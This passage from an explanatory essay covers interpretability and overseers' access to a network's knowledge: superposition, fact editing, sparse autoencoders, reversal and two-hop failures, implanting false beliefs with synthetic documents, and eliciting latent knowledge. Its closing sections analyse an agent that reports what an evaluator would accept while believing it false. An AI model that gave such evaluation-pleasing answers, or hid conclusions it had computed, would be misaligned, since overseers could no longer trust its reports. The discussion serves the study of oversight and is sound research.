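- trees: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each list has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network represents a scene by adding up the directions of whatever is present. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction:

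| What is present | Lava reading | Water reading | Trees reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lava and water | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Lava, water and trees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only lava is present, its reading is correct, but the other two are −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU unit fixes this by setting negative values to zero. When two features are present, their readings are half as strong as they should be but still identify the right features. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the activations are the same as for an empty scene, so no probe could tell the two scenes apart.

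The scheme works if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Suppose each of the three features appears in 1% of scenes, independently of the others. Then 99% of the scenes that contain any feature contain just one, and all three appear together in only one scene in a million. If each appeared in half of all scenes, all three would appear together in one scene in eight. When most features are sparse, a network therefore gains more from representing the extra feature than it loses through occasional mistakes.

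Larger networks have room for many more features. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so a network can store far more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up when many features are active at once. It is typically around 0.1 with ten other features active, and about as large as the signal with 1,000. Readings are therefore least reliable when unusually many features are active, and an overseer may not have tested those situations.

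Features in superposition share units, but each still has its own direction, so superposition doesn't support the conclusion that Ramsey and colleagues drew. Because the units are shared, an overseer who looks at them one at a time will find a confusing mixture of features.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the causal tracing method mentioned earlier to look for where a language model stores individual facts. They ran a model on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and saved its activations. They then added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle" and ran it again, so that it no longer gave the right answer. They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one word and one layer. If this brought back "Seattle", those activations had carried the missing information.

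Some of the strongest effects were in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that the weights in these layers work like a look-up table, taking in a pattern for the subject and returning facts about it. They then developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes one such fact. It works much like the pickaxe example above. ROME changes many weights in one layer at once so that one subject's pattern produces a new result, while disturbing other patterns as little as possible. After such an edit, a model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while its answers about similar subjects mostly stay the same.

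Chalmers lists this work among early attempts to interpret networks in terms of propositions. It is evidence against the claim that a network can't change one fact at a time, although whether an edit also changes what follows from the fact is a separate question. The evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where facts are stored is weaker. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, and found that they don't. Edits often succeeded in other layers, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did, even in a version of the editing task where tracing was somewhat informative.

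Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. An edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes, so the old fact may still be in the network after a successful edit. An overseer who has changed a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower has found a place where the answer can be controlled, but the model may have stored it elsewhere.

### Looking for the network's own features

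If features are overlapping directions, researchers could try to recover all of them at once without choosing concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. Like a natural language autoencoder, it learns to rebuild activations from a description of them, but its description is a list of numbers f, most of which are zero. Each number states how strongly one feature is present, and each feature has a direction d. The reconstruction is:

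h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the sum of the numbers in f, which pushes most of them to zero. Given many scenes from the example above, a sparse autoencoder with three features would ideally find the directions for lava, water and trees. Researchers then name each feature by looking at what activates it.

The number of features an autoencoder finds depends partly on how many the researchers allow. When Bricken and colleagues (2023) used a small autoencoder on a small language model, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder split this into separate features for the letters in base64, for the digits, and for base64 that encodes ordinary text, which is called feature splitting. If the list of features keeps changing with the size of the autoencoder, there may be no single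 list of concepts that the network uses, even if all of these features are real.

Absorption is more serious for an overseer. Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to a word's first letter. One seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not respond to certain words, including "short". Another feature, specific to "short", responded in its place.

The training penalty encourages this. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is at right angles to the direction for everything else the network represents about "short", and each is present with strength 1. Using both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points midway between them can produce the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.4, so training favours the combined feature and leaves the "starts with S" feature at zero.

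Something similar could mislead an overseer about pickaxes. An autoencoder might find a "tool" feature that activates for shovels and axes, and a "pickaxe" feature that includes everything the network represents about tools. The "tool" feature would then not activate when the agent sees a pickaxe. The overseer might conclude that the agent hasn't learned that a pickaxe is a tool, even though the activations contain that information.

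In direct comparisons, plain probes have generally done at least as well as probes built on sparse autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or incorrect labels, where a ready-made list of concepts ought to help. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent advantage. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe was better at detecting harmful requests, especially kinds it hadn't seen in training, and gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

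These tests suit probes, because researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labels for it. Sparse autoencoders are most useful when an overseer doesn't know what to look for. Still, if the autoencoders' features were the network's own units of knowledge, we would expect them to have performed better.

### One concept in several pieces

The networks of Ramsey and colleagues store many facts in the same weights. A network might also store one fact several times. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training often leads to both problems. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, a network splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. Those pieces also become mixed up with unrelated ones, so changing one affects the other.

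Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the picture. Researchers can also plot each hidden unit's activation at every point, which gives a picture of what that unit contributes. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to get a second network with the same layout to reproduce the skull, and the two skulls look identical.

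The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the other network, the hidden units form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened wider or the skull appeared to wink. Doing the same in the other network distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

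Suppose an overseer asks whether each network has learned that the skull is symmetric. Any model-agnostic query, which relies only on a network's outputs, would give the same answer for both. But only the Picbreeder network seems to contain something that corresponds to "the two sides match". In the other network, the overseer would find separate machinery for the left and right sides, and could change either side alone.

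The disorder might come from looking at individual units, with the orderly features lying along other directions, as in superposition. Kumar and colleagues tried one standard method for finding better directions and also varied the weights in random combinations. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways. These results make that explanation less likely, but some other description of the trained network could still reveal order.

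The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that it used different procedures for adding different things, but it could also have had one procedure and sometimes given it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that the procedures had merged or that each now worked. Studies of a network's internals are better evidence. According to work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the Othello network learned many narrow rules for updating the board, such as one that applies only if a disc has just landed on a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied.

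So probes could read the board accurately from the Othello network even though it had no general rule for how discs change colour. A query about one square has a good answer, but a query about the rule may have only a long list of partial answers. Similarly, the Minetest agent might treat pickaxes as tools when it arranges its inventory but not when it chooses what to craft. The question "Does it know that a pickaxe is a tool?" would then need a separate answer for each context.

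Nobody knows how common this is in today's large models. The skull network learned from one picture, and Kumar and colleagues haven't tested whether training on many skulls would lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it. They also don't blame the training method itself. Earlier research found that networks evolved towards a fixed target picture were also more bloated than Picbreeder's, which suggests that aiming at a single target may be part of the cause.

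### Questions in the wrong vocabulary

Every query uses the overseer's concepts, which the network may not share. Ramsey and colleagues distinguish new theories that correct earlier beliefs about a thing from those that imply the thing never existed. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that those planets didn't exist. When chemists came to understand burning, however, they decided that there was no phlogiston. An overseer could use a network that had learned modern chemistry to correct mistakes about how hot a fire gets, but the question "How much phlogiston does this log contain?" has no right answer. Ramsey and colleagues admit that there is no precise test for distinguishing the two kinds of case.

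The 2019 post's imaginary network, which learned general relativity by predicting how planets and stars move, is an example. An overseer who knows only Newton's physics might ask how strongly a star pulls on a planet. In general relativity, the planet follows the straightest path through spacetime curved by the star, and no force pulls on it. The overseer's question assumes a quantity that plays no part in the network's theory.

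A probe might not reveal the problem. The overseer could calculate the force from Newton's formula and train a probe to predict it accurately. The probe would work because the force depends only on the masses and the distance, which the network has to keep track of anyway. Changing the activations that the probe reads would probably also change the predicted orbit. The overseer would conclude from these results that the network had rediscovered Newton's law.

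Overseers can avoid this by asking only about things that both theories describe, such as where the planet will appear in the sky next year. If the network's predictions are better than Newton's, overseers learn that the network knows something physicists don't, but not what it knows. To find that out, people would have to learn the new concepts, as physicists eventually did with relativity.

Most mismatches are probably less extreme. The Minetest agent might group pickaxes, shovels and explosives under one concept, roughly "things that clear blocks quickly". This concept only partly overlaps with "tool", so a yes or no answer to the pickaxe question would be misleading. A more useful answer would list the items the agent groups together and what it does with them.

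Some knowledge may not be stored as sentences. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse with a map-like representation of places, which can be accurate or inaccurate without being structured like a sentence. He would count such states as "generalized propositional attitudes". He also expects researchers to replace everyday categories such as belief with more precise ones as they learn more about AI systems. An agent with a map of its world might have no separate record that the cave is north of the lake, but an overseer who could read the map could work that out, as well as the direction and distance between any other two places on it.

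## Does a network hold the consequences of what it stores?

An overseer may draw a conclusion from the agent's map that the agent itself never draws. With a knowledge base, this doesn't change the answer, because a proof-search program can draw the conclusion on request. A neural network has no separate program for drawing conclusions. It may store that pickaxes are tools and that tools don't stack without ever deriving that pickaxes don't stack.

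We can measure how often a model combines facts it stores by asking it two simple questions and a third that needs both answers. We should count only the cases where it gets both simple questions right, because otherwise it may just be missing one of the facts. If a model answers both simple questions correctly in 800 cases, and the combined question in 320 of those, its combination rate is 320/800, or 40%. For a knowledge base with a sound and complete reasoning program, the rate would be 100%. Researchers often report the shortfall instead, here 60%, and call it the compositionality gap.

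### Facts learned in one direction

Some consequences need only one stored fact. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models make this step. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, which means that they trained the finished model further on new text. Some sentences put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings but always in the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders:

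| Order in the training text | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When GPT-3 was trained on sentences that put the name before the description and then prompted with the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Changing the size of the model, adding more facts, and including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders made no difference. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt, so the failure isn't due to an inability to process the word "is".

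The pattern also appears with real people, though the evidence is less conclusive. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous actor 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it could identify the child in only 33% of these pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Llama models showed the same gap, although they had not been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, as GPT-4 might have been.

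A sentence doesn't always entail its reverse. For example, "a pickaxe is a tool" doesn't entail "a tool is a pickaxe", and a model would be wrong to infer it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test in terms of relations. If the training text includes a statement that A stands in relation R to B, the reversed question must use the inverse of R, as "child of" is the inverse of "parent of".

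The likely cause is that these models learn to predict each word from the words before it. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adjusts the weights to predict her name from his, but not his from hers. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments on artificial facts. Its models had learned inverse relations but failed on reversed questions, and training them on facts in both orders largely removed the failures.

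Other remedies also change how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a gain of about 70 percentage points on one task from a different way of fine-tuning Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, as in "space in woman first the was Valentina Tereshkova". They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will only ever appear in one order. Training on both orders helps the model answer, but the model stores a separate association in each direction, whereas a knowledge base would need one statement and a general rule.

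### Joining two facts

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that the question describes but doesn't name, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, who is called the bridge, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If it can write out its reasoning, it can write "John Lennon" and then answer a simple question about him, but if it must answer at once, it has to do both steps internally.

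A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that the model combined two facts. It may have read a sentence that links Yoko Ono to *Imagine* directly and stored that link as a single fact. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a made-up city). They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the individual facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn what such questions require. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

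All four models recalled the single facts. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they reasoned in writing, but otherwise they were right no more often than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the right cities were no more probable than cities shuffled at random. The combination rate without written reasoning was therefore about as low as it could be, even though the models had both facts and could join them in writing.

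The result changed when one of the facts came from the model's original training. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. They repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of those from its original training, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. If it answered correctly only when it could recall both facts, it combined them about 31% of the time (20/65). The answers couldn't have been in its training data, so the network must sometimes combine facts internally. Models also scored above zero when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

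Results are harder to interpret when both facts in a question are natural. Balesni and colleagues found that leading models of the time did worse on these questions without written reasoning than with it, and that the gap might be shrinking as models grow. But larger models also memorise more, so part of any improvement could come from answers in their training data.

More recent work suggests that ordinary training is slow to produce this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch and then tested on what may be the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years and matches each of three other people to one of the first three born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Only transformers with eight billion weights, trained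 on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied the facts. These models are small compared with today's leading ones, so the result is better evidence of how much training is needed for the first signs of the ability than of how far the ability can develop.

Training aimed at the problem can do more. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way to train a model to carry its intermediate reasoning in internal states. On two-hop questions, this method came close to the accuracy of written reasoning and clearly beat other methods that don't use it. A low combination rate therefore depends on how a particular model was trained, so an overseer can't assume that the next model will have one too. Models trained with this method would also draw more of their conclusions without leaving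 text to inspect.

### Where the second step fails

A transformer computes its answer layer by layer and can't return to an earlier layer within a single pass. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps in six models. They used questions about real people and things, and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For instance, they dropped the question about *Imagine* if a model already completed "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono".

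To find out what an activation represented, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever it is given. At the word "Imagine", John Lennon usually appeared in the early layers. Yoko Ono appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge (Lennon in this example) first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it answered incorrectly. Four of the six models showed this delay, though it was tiny in one.

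Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge sometimes appears too late, after the layers that could have looked up John Lennon's spouse have already run. The later layers may not store that fact. They tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there, a method they call back-patching. It produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions where a model stored both facts but failed to combine them, depending on the model and the position of the copied activation.

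The figure is an upper estimate of what extra layers can do, because Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. A model with 40 layers has up to 780 such pairs, so a few successes may be luck. An overseer who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which pair to trust.

Lateness also can't be the whole explanation. If the only problem were that facts sit in the wrong order, about half of all pairs should be in the right order, and models should answer about half of the two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues' models did no better than chance. The researchers then forced the order by training one range of layers on the marriages and a later range on the birthplaces, but the models still failed. They also trained the middle layers to represent the bridge, which worked for the training questions but not for new ones.

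Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a better explanation. They trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts. Some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, while the model only ever saw the others alone. The test questions used new combinations:

| Fact needed first | Fact needed second | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
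| Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | Eventually perfect |
| Only seen alone | Practised in combinations | Clear improvement late in training |
| Practised in combinations | Only seen alone | Near chance |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance |

Whether a model can answer a two-hop question depends on how it looks up the second fact. When the model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of Hay and would have to look up the birthplace themselves, which they have not been trained to do. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the upper layers' work on single facts was almost perfectly linear, as we would expect if they were just passing an answer along. Their work on two-hop questions was less linear.

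This would also explain why Llama could use the natural fact about Scala. That fact came second, after the invented one, and the model's original training data had probably mentioned Scala's creator in many contexts, including some that required using the fact as a second step. If so, accuracy should fall back to chance when a natural fact comes first and an invented one second. Balesni and colleagues did not test that order.

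Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways. They gave the upper layers extra practice on single facts presented as internal representations. Separately, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that activations could go through the same layers twice. With this looped design, the model could answer all four kinds of question. The unmodified model is a concern for an overseer because it recalled all of the single facts about equally well, so its answers to simple questions did not reveal which facts it could use in further reasoning.

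### Rules that no training example states

Networks can, however, draw conclusions that would be hard to deduce step by step from their training text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances between "City 50337" and known cities. No training example gave City 50337's location, but each distance places it on a circle around a known city, and several circles meet near one point, which is Paris. After fine-tuning, the model could often correctly answer questions about which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there.

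To make the task hard, the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. They trained each model on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. They then compared how often it gave an answer for one hidden city with how often it gave the same answer for the others, so a general tendency to answer "Paris" would not help it.

There were four other tasks. In one, the model saw individual coin flips and had to state how biased the coin was. In two more, it saw inputs and outputs and had to write down what produced them, which was a single function in one task and a pair of functions in the other. In the last, it had to work out hidden values of 0 or 1 from whether their sums were odd or even. For example, if X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, then X3 must be 0, so X2 is 0 and X1 is 1.

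A knowledge base could deduce the hidden values in the last task, because the training examples entail them. No number of coin flips entails that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, so that conclusion is outside the deductive closure. The models beat the baselines on both kinds of task, but unreliably, and they never learned some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. Both models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that later ones would do better still.

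A model can work out that City 50337 is Paris but can't work out who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The difference probably comes from training. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves thousands of predictions about distances, so training pushes the weights towards it. Reversing a sentence about Tom Cruise doesn't help to predict that sentence. On this view, a network tends to hold a consequence when doing so helped predict the training examples, whether or not the consequence follows logically.

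The timing of the inference supports this. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden values when the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. So fine-tuning had probably already stored the conclusion, and the model is unlikely to have worked it out from recalled training examples when asked. An overseer who searched the training text for a statement that City 50337 is Paris would find none.

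### Changing one fact

If a network held the consequences of its facts the way a knowledge base does, changing a fact would change whatever depends on it. When Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister in a knowledge base, the answer to "Who is the prime minister's wife?" changes automatically. Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects, and in 2023 they introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether they occur in edited language models.

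*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test called MQuAKE, which asks three multi-step questions about each new fact. Editing with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that changes many facts at once, did badly. Llama 2 7B answered 11.1% of the questions correctly with ten new facts and 0.6% with 1,000. Fine-tuning on the new facts alone scored at most 9%, regardless of the number of facts.

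Their own method, deductive closure training, makes the model write out consequences and then trains it on them. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a statement, and have it write other statements that follow from the original or contradict it.
2. Have the model estimate how probable each statement is by itself, and choose the most probable set of truth values that contains no conflict.
3. Fine-tune the model on the statements that come out true.

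Suppose the model starts from "bronze pickaxes stack", to which it gives a probability of 0.6, and generates the contradictory statement "each bronze pickaxe needs its own slot", to which it gives 0.9. They can't both be true. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if only the first is true, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 if only the second is true, and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 if both are false. The method keeps the most probable option, that only the second is true, and trains the model to treat its starting statement as false. When the starting statement is a new fact from a trusted source, the researchers fix it as true, and the method only adds its consequences.

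The table compares the results on MQuAKE:

| Method | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo, which keeps new facts in a separate memory | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Deductive closure training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

A model can get a question wrong because the edit failed or because it never knew who Sunak's wife is, so these figures don't show how often a model combines facts it does know. The column for ten facts is also based on only 30 questions in each of three runs. Even so, the method is clearly better than fine-tuning on the facts alone, though the model still gets most questions wrong.

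On Berglund and colleagues' questions about celebrities and their parents, the method raised accuracy in the untrained direction from 2.2% to 48.3%. On names and descriptions the gains were smaller, from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other. The method also made the model less likely to accept two incompatible claims, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model accepted both claims in 34.4% of test pairs before the training and 19.2% afterwards.

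Despite the name Deductive Closure Training, Akyürek and colleagues generated only one round of consequences, which falls far short of a full deductive closure. The model gains a longer list of stored facts, selected using its own estimates of what follows. But the experiment shows that a model can often generate a consequence that it would have got wrong if asked directly.

### How deeply an implanted belief goes

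An edit might change a model's answers to one kind of question and nothing else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) proposes a broader standard called belief depth. A model believes a new claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

Researchers implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, changes selected weights. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, set in a world where the claim is true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

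They tested whether the claim spread by giving the model related tasks instead of asking about the claim directly. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Models with the prompt or the documents usually acted as if the claim were true, except when it was absurd. The edited models mostly didn't. An edit often changed one aspect of the claim but left other aspects inconsistent with the change.

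Only training on the documents produced beliefs that held up when challenged. When told that they had been trained on something false and should use common sense, the prompted models often went back to the truth, while those trained on documents mostly didn't. Longer reasoning made little difference. A version of Qwen trained in the same way sometimes noted in its reasoning that 350°F is the usual advice and then chose 450°F anyway.

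Models learned absurd claims inconsistently. One trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Such a contradiction would ruin a classical knowledge base, but the network gave different answers in different contexts, so an overseer who had asked only one of the questions would have been misled.

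The researchers also applied linear probes for truth to the models' internal representations. Probes trained on ordinary facts generally classified the implanted claims as true, except for the most absurd. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama and searched for any direction that would separate the false ones from true statements. This identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

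The comparison is a little unfair to editing, because AlphaEdit changes single facts and the researchers had to cut each story into one-sentence edits. The documents described the false world in detail, including some of its likely consequences, so a model that gave the right safety rules for a very hot bakery might have been repeating something close to its training text. This is less plausible for the most distant effects, such as when the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models could also write at length, so the tests didn't measure what they can conclude in one pass.

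### Why a consequence goes missing

When a model knows the parts but gets the combined question wrong, there are three possible reasons. The weights may contain neither the conclusion nor any usable path to it from the question. The model may have such a path but be unable to follow it in a single pass. Or it may reach the conclusion internally and then output something else. Each predicts different results:

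| Explanation | Let the model reason in writing | Send activations through the layers again | Look for the answer in the original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path from the question | Fails, unless the model hits on the right starting point | Fails | Absent |
| Too much for one pass | Succeeds | Often succeeds | Absent, though the bridge may be present |
| Computed but not expressed | Usually succeeds | May succeed | Present |

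The reversal curse fits the first row best. A model given the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" has nothing to write down that leads to her son. It could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match, but that only works if he is on the list. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3's output probabilities favored the right name. This doesn't rule out a hidden answer, they note, because a model trained to imitate human writing could have drawn a conclusion without stating it.

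Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions fit the second row, because models could answer them by reasoning in writing, with no change to the weights. Biran and colleagues' results could fit the second or the third. In 33% to 65% of the cases where a model gave the wrong answer, they could still decode the right one from its activations. The model seems to have reached the right answer in those cases without expressing it, much as Gekhman and colleagues' probes gave high ranks to correct answers that the models never produced. But Biran and colleagues' decoding method puts the activation back into the model and runs it through more layers. If the activation contained John Lennon and the request for a spouse, those extra layers could have found Yoko Ono themselves.

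A linear probe would be a better test, since it can't identify anyone's spouse by itself. Researchers could take invented couples like Russ and Hay, train a probe on simple questions to recognise each birthplace in the model's activations, and apply it to two-hop questions that the model gets wrong. If the probe picked out Hay's birthplace when the question mentioned only Russ, and did so more often than a probe trained on shuffled birthplaces, the model must have computed the answer. If probing found Hay but not the city, the model didn't carry out the second step.

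The answer would change what an overseer should expect from the agent. If the agent has no path from the question to the consequence, it will probably keep missing the consequence until new training or new information provides one. If it needs more than one pass, it can reach the consequence once it has room to reason, so testing it only on quick answers would underestimate it. If it has already computed the consequence, it might act on it while its answers still suggest that it doesn't know.

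## Does a reading report what the system takes to be true?

An overseer who can't check a system's answers will find it much harder to notice when they differ from what the system has computed. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system that reviews code whether a program is correct. The system might report what it takes to be true or what the engineer would accept. These answers are the same if the engineer can spot every bug. They differ only where the engineer is wrong, and there the engineer can't tell which one the system gave.

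Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The task is to find a way to train a capable system to report what it knows, however training has shaped its internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts that they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the system represents internally, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence. The knowledge is latent from the point of view of the person asking. For example, a drone's operator might receive the same laser measurements as the drone but be unable to interpret them, so the shape of an obstacle would be latent for the operator.

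### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They describe the environment as a set of variables that influence one another. The agent observes some of them, written o, and answers questions about others. Suppose the question is about a variable Y and the agent answers y:

- The answer is truthful if Y = y.
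- The answer is honest if, in the agent's own model of the world, P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other value ŷ.

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, even if the agent isn't sure of it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and the referee repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, ignores their accurate report, and makes the wrong call. He is also honest, but his model of the world is wrong.

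Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that true answers and honest answers are the same under certain conditions. The agent's observations must be enough to determine the value of Y, and the agent must be capable enough to earn close to the highest possible reward no matter how the probabilities in its environment change. But developers can only reward answers that they or their evaluator judge to be true.

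### When the evaluator is wrong

In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect and earns a reward when its label matches a human engineer's. Suppose the engineer always overlooks loops that stop one step too early. The agent finds such a loop and is 95% sure that the code is wrong, but 90% sure that the engineer will label it correct. Answering "correct" has a 90% chance of earning the reward, and answering "incorrect" has a 10% chance. An agent that maximises its reward will answer "correct", even though it takes that answer to be false.

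Friedl and colleagues prove that if, during training, an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be an "evaluation simulator", their more general term for a human simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels one piece of code in ten at random, the true label is still the best guess at what the engineer will write.

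This theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, because the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator and a capable agent is defined as one that earns as much reward as possible. But it means developers can't fix the problem by making the agent more capable, since a more capable agent is also better at predicting what the engineer will overlook.

The developers might instead train only on code that the engineer labels correctly. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would then give these answers:

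| Code | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Code with an obvious bug | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| Code with a bug the engineer would miss | "Incorrect" | "Correct" |

Only the first two rows appear in training, so both agents earn the full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is perfect in training but errs anywhere else, a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may produce the simulator. The problem resembles that of the overseer who tests only iron pickaxes, except that here the tests leave the agent's goal undetermined.

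Economists can design rules that reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object. But an overseer wants honest answers even when nobody can check them and no reward depends on them.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training might produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Training might favour honest agents, since an agent that only reports what the code does could be simpler than one that also models the engineer. Or it might favour simulators, since a language model has already learned a lot about predicting what people write. If developers found a strategy that reliably favoured honest agents, the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

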